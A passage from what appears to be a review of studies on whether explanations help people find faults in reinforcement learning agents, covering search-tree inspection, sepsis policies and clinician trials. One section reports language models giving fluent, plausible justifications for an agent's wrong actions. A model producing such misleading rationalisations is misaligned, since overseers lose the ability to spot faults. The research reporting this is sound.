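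The RACCER study had a similar result. Its 121 participants studied ten examples for each of two agents on the dragon grid, one that avoided costly actions and one that tried to finish quickly, and then predicted each agent's actions in ten new situations. People who had seen RACCER's examples were right 76.19% of the time, compared with 70.94% for GANterfactual-RL, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.0185). When they had to choose the agent that would keep costs down or finish fast, the two groups were right only 53.17% and 58.62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and the difference between them was not significant. Gajcin and Dusparic did not include a group without explanations, so the study can't show whether either method is better than no explanation.

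Amitai and colleagues measured how much adding COViz to reward bars helps people judge an agent's priorities. They trained three cars that earned different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right. Participants saw four moments per car and judged which of two rewards it prioritized. The table shows how often they were right.

| Explanation | Study 1 (115 people) | Study 2 (49 people) |
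|---|---|---|
| Selected clips only | 31% | not tested |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| COViz and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

In the second study, everyone used all three explanations and saw the combination last, so practice may have helped them do better with it. But in the first study, each person saw only one kind of explanation, and the combination led by just as much. Even so, 57% of participants in the second study ranked COViz first and 53% ranked the combination last, including one who called it too confusing. Participants' confidence did not differ significantly between the explanations in either study. A designer who let users pick their favourite explanation could therefore easily end up with a worse one.

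### Can people explain a failure or prevent the next one?

In the ACTER study, 60 people looked at ten highway crashes with explanations and then at nine new crashes without any. For each new crash, they had to say which earlier action to change and what the car should have done instead. One group had seen complete explanations, while the other had been shown which action to change but not the better alternative.

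The two groups were about equally good at finding the action (42.59% with complete explanations and 42.22% without the alternative), and both were worse at correcting it (17.03% and 18.5%). Yet people who had seen the complete explanations rated them as more useful, detailed and actionable, and felt significantly more confident that they understood the car. Gajcin and Dusparic call this false confidence worrying. They suggest that the task was too complex, because participants had to follow a chain of events instead of studying one image. Each explanation also addressed only one crash, so participants had to work out a general rule themselves.

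In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) got much better results by explaining the failure that people were looking at. Their agent has a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after an action. They added a reverse world model, trained on the same records in reverse order. If a user expected a different action, the forward model predicts where that action would have led, and the reverse model works back to the state that would have come before it. The user then sees this state as the one the agent needed in order to act as expected.

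The researchers tested this on 70 people, using agents that made coffee from unusual ingredients, such as lava, in a small game world. They changed the world in four ways so that the agents failed. All participants saw a video and four snapshots of each failure, and 37 also saw generated images of what the agent had expected. Participants chose an object and a description of what had happened to it, with a one in 16 chance of guessing both correctly.

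| Change to the world | Correct with expected images | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed a non-essential object | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an essential object | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked an essential object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an essential object | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

The explanations added no time to the task, and people who saw them found it less demanding. They also reported more trust in the agent, although they had just watched it fail four times.

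The experiment's design limits what these numbers show. Singh and colleagues trained each agent in a single fixed layout so that any change would confuse it. The reverse model had seen only that layout too, so its images probably looked much like the original kitchen. Participants could therefore find the cause by comparing two pictures, without learning how the agent makes decisions. A control group given a photograph of the original kitchen would show how much the reverse model adds. The researchers hope that users will learn to change an agent's surroundings to get the behaviour they want, but they did not test this.

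### What separates the successes from the failures?

Some of the difference in results comes from the comparison groups. The clearest gains came in studies that compared an explanation with none, or with one that confused people. ACTER's comparison group already knew which action to change, so the full explanation had less to add. But the choice of comparison group can't account for all the disappointing results, because Huber and colleagues included a group without explanations and still found no improvement in people's choice of agent.

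The question people had to answer seems to matter more. They did well when the answer was visible in the explanation, such as a ship that never moved or a missing ingredient. They did badly when they had to reason beyond it, such as judging which strategy would score more points or inventing a better action for a new crash. RACCER's participants did predict actions in new situations, but the advantage over the other method was only five percentage points.

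The type of fault also differed. Only two studies, by Olson and colleagues and by Singh and colleagues, planted a fault for people to find, and both faults concerned what the agent saw or expected to see. The Pac-Man agents, the dragon hunters and the cars in the COViz study had different rewards, but none of those rewards was wrong. None of these studies asked people to find a bad weight.

At the bus stop, a good counterfactual would show people that the robot pushes through a queue of eight but goes round a queue of ten. Someone would still have to decide whether eight is too many to push through. The Pac-Man players got this kind of judgement wrong, and they knew little about what wins the game. A dispatcher who knows the pavements might do better, but all these studies recruited laypeople.

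## Does it help to let users question the agent?

A dispatcher who learns that the robot pushes through a queue of eight people but goes round a queue of ten will probably have more questions, such as whether it does the same when it is ahead of schedule or outside a school. They cannot get the answers from a fixed explanation, because its designers chose in advance what to show.

Debugging usually means forming a hypothesis about the fault and testing it. If the dispatcher suspects that the robot pushes through only when it is late, they need to see how it behaves at the same stop when it is early and when it is late. HIGHLIGHTS would show the moments with the largest gaps between Q-values, whether or not they were relevant to the suspicion. In *ASQ-IT*, Amitai, Avni and Amir (2023) therefore argue that an explanation should work like a conversation, in which the user can follow each answer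 with another question.

MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, let users ask "why" and "how" and showed them the rules behind its conclusion. A neural network has no such rules to show, so newer tools for questioning reinforcement learning agents base their answers on recordings of the agent, a readable copy of its policy or a simulator.

### Asking for clips of a situation

ASQ-IT searches recordings of an agent for situations that the user describes. The user chooses from drop-down menus how a clip should start, how it should end and what should change or stay the same in between. The researchers use the example of a simulated car on a highway. A user might ask for clips in which the car starts in lane 1, ends in lane 4 and stays behind another car throughout.

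The system turns the menu choices into a formula in temporal logic, a language for statements about the order of events. If s describes the start, e the end and c a condition that must hold in between, the query is:

$$(s\wedge c)\ \wedge\ X\,(c\ U\ e)$$

Here ∧ means "and", X means "from the next step" and U means "until". For our robot, s could be "queue ahead", c "within half a metre of a person" and e "past the bus stop". The search reads the recording forwards to find where a matching clip ends, then backwards to find where it starts. It never reads the recording more than twice, so it can handle long recordings.

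Users can only combine terms that a domain expert has already defined, so they cannot ask about a cue the expert left out. Logic rules have the same limitation. The results, like other clips, also don't show why the agent acted as it did.

Amitai and colleagues first checked whether 40 laypeople could use the menus. In six multiple-choice questions, participants matched queries to clips or to written descriptions. About 90% answered correctly on four of the six. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip. Many participants wanted fewer options. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) describes a similar problem. Interactive explanations of image-recognition models gave its 24 participants more control and helped them find information faster, but some of the controls were overwhelming.

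### Does choosing the clips help people find a fault?

For their second study, Amitai and colleagues built faulty cars by joining two policies. The first policy drove normally until a trigger event, such as being in lane 2 and below another car on the screen. Then the second took over. In one car it preferred the top lane, and in the other it tried to hit other cars. The 13 participants had all taken at least one course in AI or machine learning. Eight used ASQ-IT and five used HIGHLIGHTS, which gave them 40 clips in order of importance.

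For the first car, participants chose the trigger from four options. All eight ASQ-IT users found it by requesting clips of the options, and six of them recognised it as soon as they saw the right clips. The HIGHLIGHTS users had to wait for a relevant clip to appear, and they based their answers mainly on which triggers they had seen most often.

For the second car, everyone watched two videos of the fault, learned that the car was trying to crash and proposed a trigger, then used their tool to check the proposal. Six of the eight ASQ-IT users changed their hypothesis. Four of them got closer to the truth, and the other two kept the same score. Three of the five HIGHLIGHTS users rejected the correct hypothesis for a vaguer one that was only partly right. Four of the five found it difficult to confirm or rule out a hypothesis with the clips they were given.

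The HIGHLIGHTS users seem to have started ahead. At least three of the five had already thought of the correct trigger, whereas the four ASQ-IT users who improved cannot have started with full marks. Both groups had seen the same two videos of this car, so the difference may be due to chance, but it affects the comparison because the ASQ-IT users' scores had more room to rise and the HIGHLIGHTS users' scores had more room to fall.

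The planted faults also suited the tool because each had a definite trigger that users could describe through the menus. A crowding weight that is slightly too low has no such trigger, and ASQ-IT does not display rewards. The dispatcher could collect clips of the robot near queues and decide that it gets too close, but an engineer would still have to trace the problem to the weight.

The evidence is clearer for a related task, finding errors in a language model's step-by-step reasoning. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), participants identified the exact wrong step 85.2% of the time with an interactive format and 66.1% of the time with the usual text. The benefit may be different when people check an agent's behaviour instead of written reasoning.

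### Asking "Why?", "Why not?" and "When?"

Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Why?*, built a tool called PolicyExplainer that gives users rules instead of clips. Like VIPER, it trains a decision tree to copy the agent's choices. It uses the tree to answer three kinds of question:

- For "Why did the agent do this?", it shows the conditions on the path through the tree that leads to the action.
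- For "Why not do that instead?", it finds the most similar state in which the agent takes the action the user prefers, and shows the rules for both states.
- For "When does the agent do this?", it shows up to three rules for the action, choosing those that cover the most states.

The trees matched the agents' choices at least 99% of the time. Mishra and colleagues achieved this by letting the trees memorise the tasks, which had between 500 and about 10,000 states. A delivery robot on a real street would encounter far too many states for a tree to memorise.

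In one task, a robot that could hold two boxes always carried one at a time. A user who asks why it did not pick up the second box learns that it picks up a box only when holding nothing. This answer describes the behaviour exactly but does not explain its cause. The rewards the researchers list include no penalty for carrying two boxes, so a designer would still not know what to correct.

Ten computer science graduate students with little or no experience of reinforcement learning compared PolicyExplainer with an earlier tool that answers the same questions in text. All ten gave PolicyExplainer 6 or 7 out of 7 for being easy to understand, being easy to process and increasing their trust in the agent. These ratings were significantly higher than those for the text. Some participants gave up on the text explanations because of their length. In the trials they finished, participants interpreted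 the explanations correctly with both tools, so PolicyExplainer's advantage was that it took less effort.

The students then had ten minutes to explore PolicyExplainer and look for unexpected behaviour. All tried the robot with the boxes, and Mishra and colleagues report that the explanations helped them understand it. They do not report how many students worked out the rule, and nobody did this exercise with the text tool.

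The researchers also worked for several weeks with three experts who study HIV and vaccines and had no technical knowledge of reinforcement learning. The agent used six measurements, such as the amount of free virus, to recommend one of two types of drug, both or neither. A visualisation expert operated the tool while the HIV experts decided what to examine.

All three experts interpreted the explanations correctly, and two found that asking questions helped them consider other possibilities. One noticed that the agent gave similar patients the same drugs, and that one state stood apart from the rest. An outlier like this could help someone looking for a fault, but the paper does not describe any follow-up. Another expert wanted to see the agent's confidence instead of its Q-values.

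This test shows that domain experts can read the answers and have their own ideas about what to check. It does not show whether they could catch a bad recommendation, because the researchers planted no fault and did not report whether the experts agreed with the agent's treatments. The students' higher trust is hard to interpret for the same reason, since more trust helps only if the agent deserves it.

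### From a question to a repair

*Interactive Explanations* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) lets users correct an agent as well as question it. The agent plays a version of Super Mario Bros. When it does something wrong, the user pauses the game and asks why it took that action or why it didn't take another.

The system answers by filling in a template. It gives the two features of the situation that seem to matter most, along with how safe the agent expects the action to be and what the agent's next goal is. To find the goal, the system simulates two seconds of play and picks the reward component with the largest total. If the user asked about a different action, the system also looks for a change to the situation that would make the agent choose that action.

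Users can then edit the features, action and goal in the template and submit it as a correction. The agent practises in a small environment that fits the description, with the chosen goal as its only reward. The system applies what the agent has learned to every situation with the same features. A correction takes about 5 to 30 seconds.

Thirteen people who were not experts in reinforcement learning tested the system. Eight had a background in computer science and the others in design or the humanities. All had played Super Mario Bros., so they had some idea of what good play looks like. The researchers had designed a level that made the agent fail in three places:

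- It ran into enemies when there were coins above it.
- It tried to jump on an enemy but hit a platform overhead and died.
- It jumped in circles forever when it met an enemy trapped beside a pipe.

Twelve of the 13 participants got the agent through the level, and fixing the three faults took an average of 24.67 minutes. Eight made every change they wanted. Nine preferred to ask only why the agent had not taken a different action.

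The study had no control group, so it is unclear how much the explanations helped. People who know the game might have done just as well by watching the agent fail and telling it when to jump.

Participants could also fix the behaviour without finding its cause. To investigate the causes, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi changed the reward and trained eight new agents, which took three to seven hours each. Two still had all three faults, and the other six had only the first. The researchers concluded that the first fault probably came from the agent's wrong predictions about what would happen next, and the other two from a misspecified reward. The explanation for the first fault contained a clue to its cause, because it rated running to the right as certainly safe although an enemy was ahead.

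The users' corrections changed what the agent did in certain situations but left the reward unchanged. A dispatcher could use this method to make our robot go round queues at bus stops. But the crowding weight would still be too low, so the robot might keep pushing through crowds outside a theatre. The designers would also have lost the clearest sign that the weight was wrong.

### Using a language model to find the answer

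Language models let people ask questions in their own words instead of using menus. They can also help people who do not know what to ask. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) describes a system for planning tasks in which a language model suggests relevant questions.

*TalkToAgent* lets users question an agent that controls two pumps supplying four connected water tanks and has to keep the water in two of the tanks at set levels. A user can ask which measurements influenced the agent, what rewards it expects, or what would have happened if it had acted differently. A language model picks one of several explanation tools and fills in the details it needs, and a second language model explains the resulting charts.

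Users can also ask about a style of behaviour, such as a more conservative agent. The system translates this into a number, α, and changes each action accordingly:

$$a'_t=a'_{t-1}+\alpha\,(a_t-a'_{t-1})$$

Here a is the agent's original action and a′ is the altered one. Suppose a pump is at 2 volts and the agent raises it to 4. An altered agent with α = 0.3 would raise it only to 2.6 volts, and a more aggressive one with α = 1.5 would raise it to 5.

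Questioning the agent can clear up a false alarm. In one example, the water level in a tank moved away from its target before moving towards it, which could look like a fault. When the system simulated the opposite behaviour, it fixed the problem in that tank but made the same problem worse in another, and overall control was worse. An operator who saw this would have a good reason not to change the agent.

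The researchers wrote 90 test questions and measured how often the language model chose the right type of explanation. GPT-4.1 chose correctly 97.5% of the time when its instructions included examples and 96.6% without them. The smallest model they tried scored 88.7% with examples and 85.0% without. The system can therefore recognise what a question is about, but the test did not measure whether its answers are correct or useful. The researchers themselves judged the written explanations and did not test them on users.

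*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) goes further by letting the language model run its own experiments. Its system, AXIS, explains how simulated cars behave in traffic. After a user asks a question, the language model can simulate what would happen if a vehicle were added, removed or made to act differently. It can do this for up to ten rounds before giving its final answer.

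In one scenario, a car changed lanes while another was merging in front of it. When one language model prevented the merge, the first car stayed in its lane, which suggested that the merge had caused the lane change. With similar commands for pedestrians, AXIS could remove people from the queue one at a time until our robot chose a different route.

The AXIS evaluation used ten scenarios and five language models. Another language model, Claude 3.5, read each explanation in place of a human and chose the car's goal and its next action, with four options for each. The table shows how often it was right. "Alone" means the tested model wrote its explanation without using the simulator.

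| Language model | Goal, alone | Goal, with AXIS | Next action, alone | Next action, with AXIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59% | 73% | 59% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50% | 73% | 59% | 45% |
| Llama 70B | 45% | 64% | 27% | 64% |
| o4-mini | 55% | 68% | 59% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50% | 50% | 59% | 50% |

With no explanation, Claude predicted the goal correctly 56% of the time and the next action 53%. Some explanations led to worse predictions than none, especially those that Llama wrote alone. AXIS improved goal predictions for four of the five models, but improved action predictions for only two and made them worse for three. Most figures have a standard error of about ten percentage points, so many of these differences could be due to chance.

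Claude also rated how well each explanation agreed with the researchers' account of the scenario. AXIS raised the average rating for every model, by 0.23 to 0.64 points on a scale from 1 to 5. But AXIS produced an explanation after each round, and Gyevnár and colleagues counted only the one that Claude rated best for quality and correctness. A user would not know which one that was, so the benefit in practice is probably smaller.

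### Convincing explanations of wrong actions

A language model can also give a convincing reason for an action that was a mistake. Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) tested this in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* with an agent that adjusts electricity generation to match demand. The agent chose its actions by updating explicit estimates of demand, not through reinforcement learning, but the language model had much the same job of explaining those actions.

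The researchers selected cases in which the agent had changed generation in the wrong direction although its own planner rated an action in the opposite direction more highly. They asked three language models to explain 20 such actions each. Two of the models fluently justified the wrong action in 16 cases, and the third did so in 19. The models quoted correct figures, such as the level of demand, but presented the mistakes as sensible choices, for example as a way to save money or smooth out demand.

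The instructions encouraged this by asking why the agent had chosen the action, which implied that it had a good reason. They also told the models to focus on practical implications and not on the mathematics. Raval and colleagues did not record exactly how they selected the cases, and the models included older ones such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. The rate could be quite different with other instructions, cases or models. But a dispatcher would naturally ask our robot's explainer the same kind of question. If they asked why the robot pushed through the queue, the explainer might answer that the robot was keeping to its schedule and saving energy. Both reasons could be true, and the dispatcher might never learn that the crowding weight was too low.

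Raval and colleagues did not test whether their explanations would mislead human operators, but a small study of a different task gives some reason for concern. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how a language model would answer follow-up questions. When they saw the model's explanations of its own answers, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

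One possible safeguard is to check written explanations before anyone relies on them. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) describes a method that extracts rules from explanations of an agent's policy and tests whether the rules are correct. This could catch a false description of what the robot does, but an accurate description can still make a bad action sound reasonable. Raval and colleagues suggest asking the language model whether the action was justified, or having it compare the action with the next-best one, but they have not tested either suggestion.

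## What have experts found when they inspected agents step by step?

Experts can guard against a convincing explanation of a wrong action by checking the agent's individual predictions and choices against what they already know, such as a patient's medical record or the rules of a game. Doctors and engineers have found real faults this way, though almost none were in the reward.

### A sepsis policy and two patients' records

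Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but often disagree about the doses. The AI Clinician, published in 2018, is a well-known policy that recommends doses of both. In *Trajectory Inspection* (2020), Ji, Oberst and colleagues rebuilt it using its public code and the records of 20,090 intensive-care admissions. The policy sorts patients into 750 states and chooses one of 25 dose combinations every four hours. It earns 100 points if the patient is alive after 90 days and loses 100 if not.

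Training also produces a model of how patients respond, which gives the probability of each next state after each dose. Ji and colleagues used this model to simulate how patients would fare under the policy. They then compared the simulations with what had really happened, including the doctors' written notes. They chose cases in two ways:

- For surprisingly aggressive treatment, they looked for states in which doctors had given the recommended doses at most 1% of the time and had usually given much less.
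- For surprisingly good outcomes, they simulated each patient's stay five times and looked for the largest gaps between the simulated and the real rewards.

Unlike HIGHLIGHTS, these two rules compare the agent with what doctors did and what happened to their patients, so they can pick out a case even when the agent's Q-values are wrong.

The first patient was recovering from heart bypass surgery. By 20 hours into her stay, her doctors had greatly reduced or stopped both treatments, and she went home in good condition a few days later. The policy would have restarted both at higher doses, which would probably have increased her risk of fluid in the lungs. In most of the simulations, she left intensive care while still on vasopressors, although doctors would normally wean a patient off these drugs and monitor her first.

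The second patient had advanced lung cancer and pneumonia. He died after he, his family and his doctors decided against further aggressive treatment. In all five simulations he was alive 90 days later, and in two of them his stay ended after four hours. Fluids and vasopressors could not have cured his cancer, and the description of him that the policy used may not have included it.

Two strange cases are weak evidence, so the researchers looked for the same patterns in the rest of the data. The table shows how often surviving patients were on vasopressors at the end of their record or simulation. A large dose is one in the upper half of the doses given.

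| | Any vasopressor | Large dose |
|---|---|---|
| Real stays that ended in discharge | 4.9% | 2.6% |
| Real records cut off at the time limit | 10.3% | 5.6% |
| Simulated stays that ended in discharge | 52.8% | 31.2% |

The four-hour steps may partly explain this. The data contain only the highest dose in each step, so a patient who needed the drug briefly and then recovered appears to have left while still taking it.

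The cut-off records caused another problem. Each record stops after 20 steps even if the patient is still in intensive care, and the data preparation then adds a jump straight to survival or death. The model is not given the elapsed time, so it cannot learn that most of these jumps belong at step 20. If every record lasted the full 20 steps and every patient stayed in the same state, each record would contain 19 steps after which the stay continued and one after which it ended. The model would then learn that a stay has a one in 20 chance of ending at any step, and about 23% of simulated patients would leave within the first five steps, although none did in the records. Ji and colleagues found this bias towards early discharge even when they simulated the doctors' own treatment choices, which shows that it came from the model and not from the policy.

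The policy probably recommended heavy doses because it had learned from small samples. In the first patient's state, doctors had given the recommended doses only six times, and all six patients survived. They had given the most common treatment 161 times, and 13 of those patients died. The policy therefore preferred the heavy doses, but six patients in a row would survive about 60% of the time even if the doses made no difference. Ji and colleagues then examined the 100 states in which doctors had used the recommended treatment least, an average of 6.4 times per state compared with 154.5 for the most common treatment. The most common treatment included no vasopressors in 99 of these states, yet the policy recommended them in 87.

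Most of these faults were in the data and the model. The researchers suspected one fault in the reward, because the second patient's doctors may have been aiming for his comfort while the policy was trained for survival. A designer who saw only the heavy doses might have added a penalty for vasopressors to the reward. This would have lowered the doses, but the model would still have discharged patients too early.

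The policy's score would have been little help. Ji and colleagues point out that methods for estimating such scores from old records have also given high scores to a policy of never giving drugs.

Only one of the four researchers is a physician, and the team had no comparison group, so it is unclear whether other doctors would find the same faults or whether another method would find them faster. They also selected the most suspicious cases, so their results can't be used to estimate how often the policy gives bad advice. They suggested repairs but did not report a corrected policy.

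### Reading an agent's search tree

Some agents simulate the future every time they act, and people can inspect those simulations directly. Researchers at Oregon State University built such an agent for Tug of War, a game that runs on the StarCraft 2 engine. The game has two lanes, and each player has a base at the end of each lane. Every 30 seconds, the players buy buildings that produce soldiers, who march down the lane and attack. A player wins by destroying one of the opponent's bases. The agent's reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, which leaves little room for misspecification.

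The agent has three learned parts. One ranks the possible purchases so that the agent can ignore the weak ones, one predicts the next state, and one estimates the chance of winning from a state. The agent uses them to build a search tree that covers two rounds, and values each purchase a by assuming that both players will do what is best for themselves:

$$V(a)=\min_{e}\,\max_{a'}\,\min_{e'}\ \hat v\big(\hat T(\hat T(s,a,e),\,a',\,e')\big)$$

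Here a′ is the agent's next purchase, e and e′ are the opponent's purchases, T̂ is the predicted next state and v̂ is the estimated chance of winning. The formula is sound, so a bad purchase must come from an error in one of the learned parts.

For Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, five people who had built the agent or its software spent about four hours looking for flaws in these trees. They started with 13 games that the agent had lost. The early decisions told them little because nearly every purchase had the same estimated chance of winning. They therefore concentrated on moments just before the estimate dropped suddenly and on decisions where it varied sharply between purchases. The flaws they found included these:

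- The agent predicted that a damaged base would regain health, which the rules do not allow.
- It predicted enemy soldiers of a type that the enemy had no building to produce.
- It predicted different numbers of soldiers in one lane depending on purchases in the other.
- It predicted that its own base would be destroyed, then gave itself a chance of winning afterwards.

The agent probably played better than most people with some experience of the game, but a weaker player can still see that a base cannot heal. The team also wrote a script to look elsewhere for the first flaw, the agent's expectation that a base would regain health. In four of six lost games, the agent made this mistake shortly before losing. The team suspected that the agent had seen too few weak bases late in training, because by then it usually won, and suggested more practice in such situations.

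### Can players without AI training find the same faults?

The builders knew how the agent worked and could choose where to look. To help people who know the task but not the AI, the Oregon State researchers adapted the After-Action Review, a method that the US Army devised for debriefing soldiers after training. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI’s Faults with AAR/AI*, describe seven steps:

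1. A facilitator explains the task and its rules.
2. The facilitator explains the agent's objective.
3. For each decision, the facilitator goes over what was supposed to happen.
4. The reviewer describes what did happen.
5. The reviewer says why it happened.
6. The reviewer writes down what can be learned from that decision.
7. After the last decision, the reviewer draws general lessons about the agent.

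The third step in the experiment was a prediction. A dispatcher reviewing our delivery robot this way would have to write down what it should do at the bus stop before seeing what it did. If the dispatcher then read an explanation that presented the robot's action as good because it saved time, they would have their own answer to compare it with.

Khanna and colleagues tested the method on 65 people who had played strategy games for at least ten hours and had never taken a class in AI or machine learning. They all watched the Tug of War agent lose a game and saw the same part of its search tree at two decisions. Their task was to mark any problems in the tree. The researchers had chosen ten faults that the agent already had, five in its predictions of the next state and five in its estimates of the chance of winning, and had exaggerated those that were hard to notice.

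The 33 people in the review group answered questions about what the agent had done, why, and what they would change. They could label each problem and had to finish one row of the tree before starting another. The other 32 described only what the agent had done and searched the tree however they liked.

| Average per person | With review | Without review |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
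| Share of the ten faults found | 23% | 8% |
| Faults found as a share of problems reported | 18% | 12% |

All three differences were statistically significant, though the last only narrowly (p = 0.046). According to the paper's summary, people in the review group were almost six times as likely to find a given fault, but that figure is an odds ratio. Measured in percentages, they found just under three times as many faults.

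They also raised more false alarms. By a rough calculation from the averages, each person in the review group filed about 11 reports that added no fault from the list, compared with five or six in the other group. Some of these reports repeated a fault the person had already found, and others may have described real weaknesses that were not among the ten, but a designer would still have to read them all.

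People in the review group spent more time on both decisions, so it is unclear how much of their success came from the questions, the labels, the fixed order or the extra time. Those whose labels were about game concepts, counting or the agent's predictions tended to score higher. One participant noticed that the tree gave a total of nine marines while the map showed only six.

Even with the review, people missed about three-quarters of the faults, although the researchers had already picked decisions that contained them. In ordinary use, someone would first have to find those decisions. In *Why did my AI agent lose?*, Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues extend the review to whole games to help users do this. Their tool charts base health and army size over time, so that users can pick out a suspicious moment before they open the tree.

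The researchers give the example of an imaginary user who traces a loss to a decision where the opponent bought nine marines but the agent had expected a single soldier of another type. She then finds two purchases that differ by one marine but whose estimated chances of winning are 98.7% and 0.5%. The example comes from a real agent, but the researchers did not test whether real users would take the same steps.

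### Rules that check every prediction

A person can read only a few branches of a search tree, and the agent produces thousands. Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Value*, adapted CheckList, a method for testing language software, to get round this. The user writes a rule describing something that should never or rarely happen, and the system searches every tree in a recorded game for violations. This rule finds predictions in which the enemy's top base regains more than five points of health:

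```
outputState.enemyHealthTop - inputState.enemyHealthTop > 5.0
```

Some rules check a single state, for example to see whether soldiers exist without a building to produce them. Others, like the one in the example, compare a state with the one predicted to follow it. A third kind tests symmetry by swapping the two lanes or the two players and checking whether the agent's predictions swap as well.

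The agent's developers tried this on one lost game, which contained 103,520 predicted changes of state. About a quarter of these, 26,540, violated the example rule, and 2,403 violated the same rule for the agent's own top base. The agent won 80% to 90% of its games, so it was hard to tell from its win rate that it had failed to learn such a basic rule.

The researchers then asked seven graduate students to write rules. All had taken a course in reinforcement learning, but none knew the game or the tool. After a 30-minute tutorial, they spent the rest of a two-hour session writing 126 rules. The researchers judged that 98 were correct and another 12 described events that deserve suspicion. The other 16 were wrong because the students had misunderstood the game.

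About two-thirds of the usable rules were original, and some were of kinds the researchers had not thought of. The most common subject was a wrong prediction of victory or defeat, such as predicting a chance of winning in a lane after losing the base there. Counting rules is a poor way to measure how thoroughly someone has tested an agent. One student wrote 41 usable rules that mostly checked whether values stayed within their limits. Another wrote only 13, but they covered ten of the 15 subjects the researchers identified.

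This study had no comparison group either. A rule violation also shows only that a prediction was wrong, and the agent might have made the same purchase with a correct prediction. To decide which violations matter, designers would have to correct the predictions and see whether the agent's choices change.

### Do doctors notice bad advice?

In the studies so far, people had time to search for faults and knew this was their task. But doctors who use an agent at work have a patient to treat, and they see its recommendation without the simulations behind it.

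In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor prescribed fluids and vasopressors for six patients with sepsis, before and after seeing advice on a screen. The researchers had made up the advice, and for two of the patients it was unsafe because the doses were far too high or too low.

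The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. They would either stop or ask for a senior opinion on 92% of the unsafe ones. But the errors were extreme, and doctors who had tried out the cases beforehand agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels, according to *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*. A dose only somewhat too high would be harder to catch. Unsafe advice was also unusually common in this experiment. If it made up one recommendation in 20 and the doctors behaved the same way, only about 13% of the recommendations they stopped would be unsafe.

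The screen showed four kinds of explanation, including the gap in Q-value between the recommended treatment and the alternatives. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where 19 of the doctors looked. They looked at the screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, but they did not look significantly more at the explanations or go back to the patient's data. They seem to have recognised the bad doses from their own knowledge. Every doctor had the explanations, so the study cannot show how well they would have done without them.

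Doctors have also judged advice from a real policy. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) retrained the AI Clinician on newer records and showed its recommendations to 24 intensive-care clinicians. They chose four patients for whom its advice differed from what most doctors had done. Each clinician treated one patient without advice, one with only a recommendation, and two with a recommendation and an explanation. One explanation listed the measurements that had placed the patient in a particular state. The other compared five treatments and showed how often doctors had used each, which could have revealed that a recommendation was based on only a few cases.

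When the advice came with an explanation, the clinicians found it more useful and felt more confident in their decisions, but they did not seem to follow it more or less often. Many accepted one part of a recommendation and rejected or delayed another, which the researchers call negotiation. Nobody knows the right treatment for these patients, so the study could not test whether the clinicians rejected the right parts. Every clinician also saw the displays in the same order, with the explanations last, so growing familiarity may account for some of the higher ratings.

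A later experiment, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), did have a standard to judge by, because five specialists first rated every possible treatment for its six difficult cases. The researchers then gave the cases to 228 critical-care physicians. The AI advice was based on death rates among similar past patients, not on reinforcement learning, but the researchers scored it with a method common for learned policies. Across 6,928 patients, it scored better than the original doctors, though that advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case.

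Physicians working alone chose one of the best treatments 47.1% of the time, and those who saw a single recommendation did so 56.3% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). Always following the recommendation would have led to one of the best treatments only 31.8% of the time. When the advice was poor, many physicians chose a treatment next to the recommended one, with a slightly different dose or one more drug, and these choices were much more likely to be among the best than treatments further away. But physicians were about as likely to adopt a poor recommendation unchanged as a good one.

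A doctor who lowers a recommended dose protects the patient, but the designers won't learn of the fault unless they compare the recommendations with the prescriptions. The same could happen on a power grid. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023), an agent proposes actions within three seconds and a human operator confirms the best one. An operator who kept passing over the same bad proposal would prevent harm, but the agent would keep proposing it.

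Some researchers plan to use doctors' judgement to test a system's safety before it reaches patients. *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* describes a study in which 350 clinicians will try to distinguish a system's treatment advice from real clinicians' decisions. If they cannot, the researchers will take this as a strong sign of safety. Such a test might reveal the AI Clinician's unusual doses, but a system that had learned a common human mistake would still pass.

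### What did domain experts and AI experts each catch?

In Tug of War, both groups caught much the same kinds of error, such as impossible soldiers and bases that healed. The game's rules are simple enough for an AI student to learn in half an hour. The main difference was that the AI experts turned one odd prediction into a rule, used it to check 100,000 other predictions, and could suggest which situations had been too rare in training. We cannot say which group was better at finding faults, because the players searched two chosen decisions for ten known faults, while the students wrote rules with no list of known faults to measure them against.

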